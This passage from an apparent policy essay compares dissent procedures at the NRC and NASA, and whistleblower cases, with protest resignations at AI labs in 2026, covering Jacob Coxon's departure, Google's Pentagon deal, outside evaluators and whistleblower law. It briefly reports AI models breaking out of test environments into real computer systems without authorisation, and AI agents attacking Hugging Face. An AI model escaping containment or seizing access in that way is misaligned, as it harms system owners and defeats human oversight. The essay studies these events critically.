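The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a more demanding procedure since 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. An employee who disputes an established position can file a Differing Professional Opinion. A panel, normally of at least three people from outside the chain of command, investigates and reports to a senior manager. The employee can suggest candidates for one seat and can stay anonymous by working through a surrogate. Under the NRC's (2023) rules, the manager must give a decision with reasons and set completion dates for any follow-up work. The employee can appeal the decision.

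The State Department has to answer a dissenter, while the NRC has to resolve the dispute. Technical disputes are easier to resolve, because a panel can't check a judgement about Iraq the way it can check calculations. For this reason, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a duty to resolve disputes in any government project to build AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks.

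Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have obtained corrections through formal dissent. In 2019 one employee appealed after managers rejected his objection about reactor fuel, and the agency clarified its policies and thanked him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* says that regulators' errors at two nuclear plants might have gone unnoticed if staff had not formally contested them.

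The procedure was slow, and employees thought it was risky. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed an opinion, every respondent reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. The group was small, because the agency received only about three opinions a year, and the survey measured what people believed had happened to them. But colleagues deciding whether to file would hear the same stories.

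*Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review (Harrison, 2018), found wide agreement that the NRC would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. This is a decent reason, but Ball's colleagues also valued giving him a hearing. A duty to resolve dissents guards against hearing them without acting on them only if the people deciding are willing to find that the agency was wrong.

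In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling these opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff will rank each dispute by safety importance, work on it full time, and check whether the agency has already addressed it. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that many of the disputes were not very significant and that reviews would remain thorough.

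A quicker answer is useful because a dissenter may have little time before a decision takes effect, but people often disagree about how important the problem is. NASA's booster managers had stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly before Challenger, so a similar ranking might have put Boisjoly's concern near the bottom. The check for old issues has a similar weakness, because a familiar problem can still be uncorrected, as Robert Pollard complained in 1976.

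NASA created its own dissent procedure after losing Columbia. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the agreed facts and each side's position, and a manager decides. In urgent cases they can argue in person instead. A dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA, which has happened at least twice. Work on the disputed decision usually stops in the meantime, but a manager may go ahead by formally accepting responsibility for the risk. Under this procedure, Rodney Rocha would have had an official way to send his warning about Columbia up the chain of command.

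The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had also recommended that an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Harrison notes that NASA now separates technical authority from authority over programmes. An engineer should therefore be able to take a safety problem to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule.

It is hard to say how well NASA's dissent process works, because the agency has no central record of how many dissents there have been or how many succeeded. Two cases that a NASA safety manager helped with took between four and seven months. At that pace, a dissent about a problem in orbit would be resolved far too late unless managers treated it as urgent.

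### Thirty whistleblowers

If institutions often absorb internal objections, people who persist should end up taking them outside. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found this pattern in a random sample of 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, covering 15 industries. They drew the sample from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and used interviews and press reports to record what each person knew, did and suffered.

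At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 77 per cent reported the wrongdoing while they still worked for the organisation. Half first reported it to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of between 43 and 57 per cent, a range that reflects cases where the outcome was unclear. Between 17 and 30 per cent benefited, including Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement of a pollution case.

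These figures probably exaggerate how often people have to report outside their organizations. Someone who persuades her manager to correct a fault is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only famous cases in which the person succeeded in reporting wrongdoing. They note that an earlier study without this bias also found that people turned to increasingly independent recipients over time, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages. The sample is also so small that, even if the lists represented all whistleblowers fairly, its 30 cases would be consistent with career damage for anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of whistleblowers.

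### When the institution is right

An institution may also hear an objection and correctly judge it wrong. Dissenters can't all be right, because they often want opposite things. Berndt and Holzer write that some officials use the Dissent Channel to argue that a policy is too weak, and others to argue that it is too strong. The officials who resigned over Bosnia wanted the United States to do more, while those who resigned over Iraq wanted it to stay out.

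A run of rejections is therefore weak evidence that an institution isn't listening. If one dissent in five is correct and an agency judges every dissent correctly, it still has an 11 per cent chance of rejecting ten in a row. It would almost never reject 40 in a row, but at three formal opinions a year, the NRC would take more than 13 years to receive that many.

The quality of the institution's answer is usually better evidence. General Electric may have been wrong about its spray nozzles, but it answered its former engineers' claim with test results and technical reasons. It also helps if someone else re-examines the question, as BDO did when it audited Super Micro's accounts after Ernst & Young had resigned. Another sign is whether decision-makers hold both sides to the same standard. NASA's managers did not do this on the night before Challenger's launch.

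## What have protest resignations from AI labs led to so far?

There is no good evidence that any AI lab has changed a decision because of a resignation alone. Google came closest in 2018, when it gave up a military contract after several employees resigned. But thousands of others had signed a petition, and Google later accepted similar work. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than earlier ones, and it came when the labs were already discussing whether to slow down.

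### Project Maven

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the total reached roughly 4,000 and several people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

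Belfield thinks AI staff won such concessions because they shared a culture and because companies were competing for scarce specialists. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" for this reason. The resignations probably helped by showing that some who had signed the letter might leave too. But nobody has published evidence of how much Google's managers feared this, or whether the petition and the bad publicity would have been enough without the resignations.

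The programme continued after Google withdrew. By 2026 the data company Palantir was running a Maven system that helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Google also removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025.

### Google's agreement with the Pentagon in 2026

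In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that under the agreement the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts said the agreement did not oblige the Pentagon to comply. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 eventually did. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

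Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter that staff had lost influence since 2018. Layoffs had weakened their position, and Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Google also had less reason to refuse, because OpenAI, xAI and several other companies had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had rejected them, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products.

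OpenAI said it would renegotiate parts of its own agreement after staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal. As with Maven, the resignation was one of several pressures.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent Google's deal before he left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he writes that he did not expect Google to care if 100 research engineers quit. He thought that ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or even just Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI's staff were so powerful in 2023 because they were hard to replace as a group, and Turner's reasoning about Dean was the same for a single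 person.

About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, and he and Turner had lunch on 17 March. Turner suggested that Dean lead a body to review government contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to check that the Pentagon kept to them. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they never gave him an assessment, and in late April he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

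His campaign may have had some effect before that. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract in 2018, and that the legal brief had added to their concern. If the report is right, the protest over Maven still made officials cautious eight years later, though they made a deal anyway.

Turner published his account on 15 July. He could hardly have described the proposal and what became of it while still an employee. His account gives only one side, and he chose not to reveal most of what Dean said at lunch. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, also resigned over the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Neither resignation appears to have changed the agreement. Dean left Google by early August. Turner praised him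 for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build superintelligence, and suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

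Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left Anthropic after four months and that employees' shares vested after six. The shares he gave up might have been worth a great deal, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which answered a common suspicion that such warnings are a way of advertising how powerful a company's products are. He did keep his equity in OpenAI.

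Coxon did not disclose any particular violation, although the headline called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure would force it to cut corners. His warning was mostly a prediction about systems that did not exist yet, whereas Roger Boisjoly and Robert Pollard had warned about specific parts of a rocket and a reactor.

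Some of his colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

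In its first statement, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 13 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes both statements, argues that Amodei accepted Coxon's description of the danger but not his remedy.

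### What was already under way

The labs had been under pressure since the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that both companies said at the time they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards.

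In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and by September more than 1,300 had signed. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Beatrice Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated the incidents. If so, people who stayed at the labs had obtained a concrete concession before Coxon resigned. The concession was limited, since OpenAI began training a new, significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

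Senator Bernie Sanders was also working on a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned, so it can't be counted as a result of the resignation. Coxon may, however, have made more people aware of the bill.

### What followed

Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Coxon appeared on a national political programme on 13 September, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). But Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not explained what the public was supposed to do about the risk.

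Anthropic took its main step on 12 September, four days after the resignation. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The same day, Beatrice Nolan reported that Anthropic would also give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026).

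Most of the evidence suggests that Coxon did not cause this. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over "the last few months" and that two things had convinced him. One was how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer, including its growing role in improving itself. The other, according to paddo, was an incident in which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The idea of "pacing" had also appeared in the July letter. Anthropic also seems unlikely to have worked out a policy on permanent access for outsiders in only four days.

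The resignation may still have affected when Amodei published the essay or how strongly he worded it. As a chief executive about to sell shares to the public, he also has reasons not to credit a departing critic. A draft from before 8 September would show how much, if at all, he changed the essay afterwards.

Anthropic also announced much less than Coxon wanted. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. Coxon had similarly written that private companies should not make these decisions alone.

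Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, later in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December.

The labs made further commitments in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had made agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. These commitments changed who could see inside the companies, but they followed from the programme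 Amodei had set out in September, and no public evidence connects them to Coxon.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they included outside testing and a speed limit intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for rules that would also bind their competitors. This fits Coxon's view that each lab keeps going because it expects the others to, but the July letter had already asked for government help with the same problem.

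### Why Coxon reached so many more people

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million. These counts cover different lengths of time, and X can count several views from one person, so fewer people may have seen each post.

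paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who agreed with him. Earlier resigners had mostly met silence from people still at the company, so readers could dismiss them as unhappy former employees. It is harder to dismiss a warning that the head of alignment research repeats under his own name. But the influence could also have run the other way, because a post that was already spreading gave colleagues more reason to comment on it.

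Lichtenberg points instead to public anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Opposition to them barely existed when Leike resigned, but became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. This may have made people more receptive to criticism of AI companies. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sharma resigned as opinion was turning and still received only a sixth as many views as Leike. Concern about electricity bills also differs from fear of extinction.

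The summer's incidents probably mattered too, since readers had just seen news of models breaking into real systems. Coxon's announcement also had some professional help. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. People often brief a newspaper before an announcement, so this is no reason to doubt him, but it may have given the post an early advantage.

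Early advantages can grow through an information cascade, in which people copy others instead of relying on their own judgement. Suppose each reader can tell whether a warning is sound 70 per cent of the time, and shares it if it seems more likely to be sound than not. The first two readers judge it sound and share it. The third doubts it, but two people's judgements outweigh his own, so he reasonably shares it too. Everyone after him does the same. An equally good warning may not spread if its first two readers are sceptical.

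### Why the attention is not evidence

In this example, a reader who began with no opinion should think the warning 84 per cent likely to be sound after the first two people share it. The next 100,000 shares should not raise that figure, because those people were copying. Lichtenberg cites related work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how a claim can seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. This process can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience is no reason to believe him more than Leike or Sharma.

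The support from Coxon's colleagues is better evidence, but mainly for his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks were in a position to confirm this, and they did. Hubinger did not endorse the claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, since he thought it was trying its best. His belief that AI could cause extinction also does not establish that it could.

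Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent was a personal estimate. The Next Web notes that such estimates are not measurements, and that many serious researchers give much lower ones. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Beatrice Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. This suggests that Hubinger's view is not eccentric, although his estimate covered only the next ten years. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all worked at Anthropic and had probably seen much of the same evidence. People who already worried about AI were also more likely to join the company, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

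Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Outsiders can learn more about the danger itself from the break-ins that summer, in which models got out of test environments and into real companies' systems without anyone asking them to. The break-ins support Coxon's concern that the labs' controls were not keeping up, but they don't show whether more capable models would threaten everyone's lives.

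## Which features of the precedents carry over to AI labs?

AI researchers can find new jobs more easily than almost anyone else who has resigned in protest, because rival labs compete to hire them. But the law doesn't require any member of staff to approve a model before a lab trains or releases it, whereas a listed company can't file complete accounts without an auditor's signature. The table compares staff at AI labs in late 2026 with people in four of the earlier fields.

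| Feature | Manhattan Project | Shuttle and Boeing | Government | Auditing | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How replaceable is the person? | Very; one physicist among many | Fairly; managers can also overrule specialists | Very; a successor is usually ready | Slowly; a new firm must do its own audit | Fairly, except for large groups and a few leaders |
| Will a rival hire them? | No rival to join | Few competitors | Private employers may | Other clients will | Yes, quickly |
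| Are they free to speak? | Hardly at all in wartime | Yes, but they risk retaliation | On policy, but not on secrets | Some reasons must become public | Partly; confidentiality agreements still apply |
| Can outsiders check the danger? | Not during the war | Largely, from tests and wreckage | Often not, if the evidence is secret | A second firm can repeat the audit | Incidents partly, forecasts hardly |
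| Can one approval stop the work? | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Often, in effect | No |
| Who can compel a response? | The president | NASA, the FAA and Congress | Congress and the courts | The SEC | California and the EU, on some questions |
| What does leaving cost? | For Rotblat, suspicion of spying | Perhaps a career in a small industry | Often the chance to return | One client's fees | Unvested shares, sometimes worth millions |

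Being able to find another job easily helps little if people object to the work itself, because a rival lab would want them to continue it. Jobs outside the industry usually pay much less, so leaving the industry is a more costly signal than moving to a rival, but fewer people can afford to do it.

### The bomb as a precedent

The law professor Roberto Tallarita makes the best recent case for comparing AI labs to the Manhattan Project. In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), he searches Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they knew could destroy civilisation, and finds that those reasons resemble what AI developers say today. Some scientists thought the discovery was inevitable, so asking whether to make it was pointless. Others thought the enemy would make it first. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the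 British government that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still recommended building one, because Germany might be building one too and the only effective reply would be a counter-threat.

James Chadwick, who later let Joseph Rotblat leave the project, concluded in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. He started taking sleeping pills, and in 1969 he said he had not missed a night since. He went on to lead the British team. Tallarita also suggests that people can accept a danger in theory without quite believing in it. He includes himself, because he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 without meaningfully changing his life.

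If Tallarita is right, a resignation over AI will persuade few colleagues, because most of them already know about the danger and have a reason to stay. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, describes an engineer who expects AI to kill everyone but doubts that his own choices affect this. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Drake Thomas wrote while working on safety at Anthropic that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Someone can consistently say this and stay if they think that resigning would not improve the chances by that much, or that their work at the company does more good.

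Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same project, concluding that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. The history supports this mainly for the early years, when Frisch and Peierls helped to start the British bomb programme with a short memorandum. By the time Rotblat left, the project was too large for one physicist to matter much.

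The comparison is weaker in other respects. Ord's (2022) study of how countries developed atomic weapons examines the labour and money the Manhattan Project required and the part secrecy played. One government supplied the money, employed or directed the scientists, and decided what they could say. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons and space exploration, has developed mostly in private companies with little government oversight. AI staff can therefore speak publicly while the work continues, as Rotblat could not. But President Truman could have stopped the bomb with one order, whereas a resignation that persuaded one AI lab to stop would leave the others running.

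The AI race also differs from the race for the atomic bomb. Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left when he heard that Germany wasn't building one. AI researchers are unlikely to get such news, because their rivals release new models every few weeks. Someone who joined a lab to keep ahead of a competitor will probably never have Rotblat's clear reason to leave, and would have to decide instead that racing is the wrong response. According to Slashdot, Jacob Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's leaders in particular over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race. He said the company justified its part in the race by "a belief in its inevitability".

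In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) rejects that belief and argues that states should protect their citizens if Congress does not act. The evidence from the atomic bomb is mixed. Several countries built one, which suggests that the race was hard to stop, but many others that could have built one chose not to.

### Schedule pressure without a known fault

AI labs are in a hurry, a problem their engineers share with those at Thiokol and Boeing. Hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself whether "things are moving too fast".

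Before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly could point to a particular seal and a temperature. The Federal Aviation Administration had to certify the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it. After the Challenger disaster and the 737 MAX crashes, investigators recovered wreckage and questioned witnesses under oath. People who had objected beforehand could then show that their objections were relevant.

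AI staff who warn about losing control of future systems have much less evidence to cite. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. So even the people who know most can't name an equivalent of Thiokol's 53°F limit.

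Some outsiders don't accept that a danger of this kind exists. One example is the computer scientist Cal Newport's September 2026 essay, *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. If a model did escape control and cause a catastrophe, it would be too late for an investigation to prove the resigners right.

The comparison with engineering is much closer when the warning is about something that exists now. Suppose an engineer knows that a test environment has an open connection to the internet, and that her manager has put off fixing it until after a release. Other engineers can check the connection, and if a model gets out through it, they can check whether she had warned anyone. The break-ins of summer 2026 were failures of roughly this type, and both labs slowed some training afterwards, which gives some reason to think that labs respond to specific failures.

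David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, recently quit and wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His proposal would make labs more like the precedents by creating the approvals and inspections that labs lack. It would help future dissenters, since they could take a warning to someone with the power to refuse a licence. But Robert Pollard resigned from a nuclear regulator that had this power because he thought it was approving plants with known defects.

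### What departing staff are allowed to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The news site Vox reported that the agreement also forbade them to mention it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused anyway and was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth.

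After the report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company removed it and told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Former employees still had to protect trade secrets.

An agreement like this makes criticism rarer but more convincing, because each critic has visibly given something up to speak. Removing it lets more people speak, but readers have less evidence that each one is sincere. Coxon's sacrifice was different, since people at many companies lose unvested shares if they leave early.

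Non-disparagement agreements may still be in use. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese article about top researchers deserting their companies, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It says that people may have to sign a promise not to disparage the company in order to keep their vested shares. The eight left in different years, so the article may be describing a practice that has since ended.

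California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, contains the first whistleblower protections written specifically for frontier AI. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Act also protects reports that the developer has violated the Act. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously within the company and must give them monthly updates on its response.

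This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would probably not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not a post on X or an interview with a newspaper. A more general California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

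Engineers can also meet the test of a specific danger more easily than forecasters can. For a government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests loosening a similar test in federal law, so that someone would only need to reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Coxon's warning might pass that test. A sincere but mistaken disclosure that gave valuable research to competitors might pass too, which is a good reason to combine a looser test with a recipient who would keep disclosures confidential.

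The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. They are broader than California's in some respects. They protect former workers and contractors, and authorities must normally tell a whistleblower within three months what they have done about the report. They can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if earlier reports led to no appropriate action or if the public is in imminent danger. But most staff of the leading labs work in the United States, and it is doubtful how much the European rules would help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

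Congress has done less. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would cover current and former workers nationwide and stop companies from making them waive their rights. It doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. Existing securities law offers some protection. Companies may not prevent staff from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had done so. Employees of listed companies have further protection if they report fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's staff would gain this if the company went public. They would still need to show that the company might have misled investors, not just that it was taking a terrible risk.

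### Could an evaluator's withdrawal work like an auditor's?

Since autumn 2026, some outsiders have known nearly as much about Anthropic as its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators with deep access to share their evidence and conclusions. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Dario Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

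The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any of it, but did neither. Under the new terms, Anthropic has no veto. It can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

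The first major assessment under the new terms was much less complete than the earlier review. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. This reason is believable, and greater access leaves more to redact, since the earlier reviewers had worked only from the company's own risk report. Readers still have to trust METR on the central question of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research.

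OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are somewhat tighter. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Investors also take an auditor's opinion largely on trust, because they never see the working papers. They can do so partly because auditors apply published accounting standards, which should lead another firm to a similar answer. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic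 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR also discloses that some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside.

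The point about social ties is serious. The point about revocation is less decisive, because companies can dismiss auditors too. Dismissing an auditor still has consequences, because the company must announce the change and find a replacement. Auditors also depend on their clients for fees, while METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

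METR has already shown that it can disagree with Anthropic without leaving. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers learned much more from this than they would have from a resignation, because METR identified the claim it disputed.

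A withdrawal would be most useful if an evaluator could no longer publish such disagreements. Outsiders would learn much from it only if a notice distinguished a serious dispute from an ordinary ending, such as one caused by a lack of staff. The notice could state who ended the arrangement, whether the evaluator and the lab had an unresolved disagreement about findings, access or redactions, and whether the evaluator still stood by its earlier conclusions. This need not reveal how a model works. A lawyer who disowns an opinion letter gives a similar warning without disclosing the client's secrets.

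The company would have to give up the right to redact or delay those few statements, and a deadline of a few days would stop it from dragging out negotiations over them until after a release. A regulator should also receive the notice, preferably with the confidential details. Evaluators could also publish a short statement every quarter that they had received the access they asked for, so that outsiders would know to ask why if one was missing.

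Even a good notice would be harder to interpret than an auditor's. Companies change auditors often enough for researchers to study what follows, whereas only a handful of organisations work inside AI labs and nobody knows how often they would leave for ordinary reasons. The notice also wouldn't stop a lab from releasing a model. Super Micro had to replace Ernst & Young before it could file its accounts, but Anthropic could release a model the day after losing METR. A withdrawal could block a release only if a law or a binding contract required a current assessment.

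### What happens to leverage when AI does the research?

Staff at AI companies told CNN in September that they expected to lose bargaining power as AI got better at improving itself. In an excerpt that Slashdot reproduces, one researcher who had recently left a top lab said "you'll be able to replace many of the staff with models". Being able to do so would weaken any threat by staff to resign together.

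According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On those figures, without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

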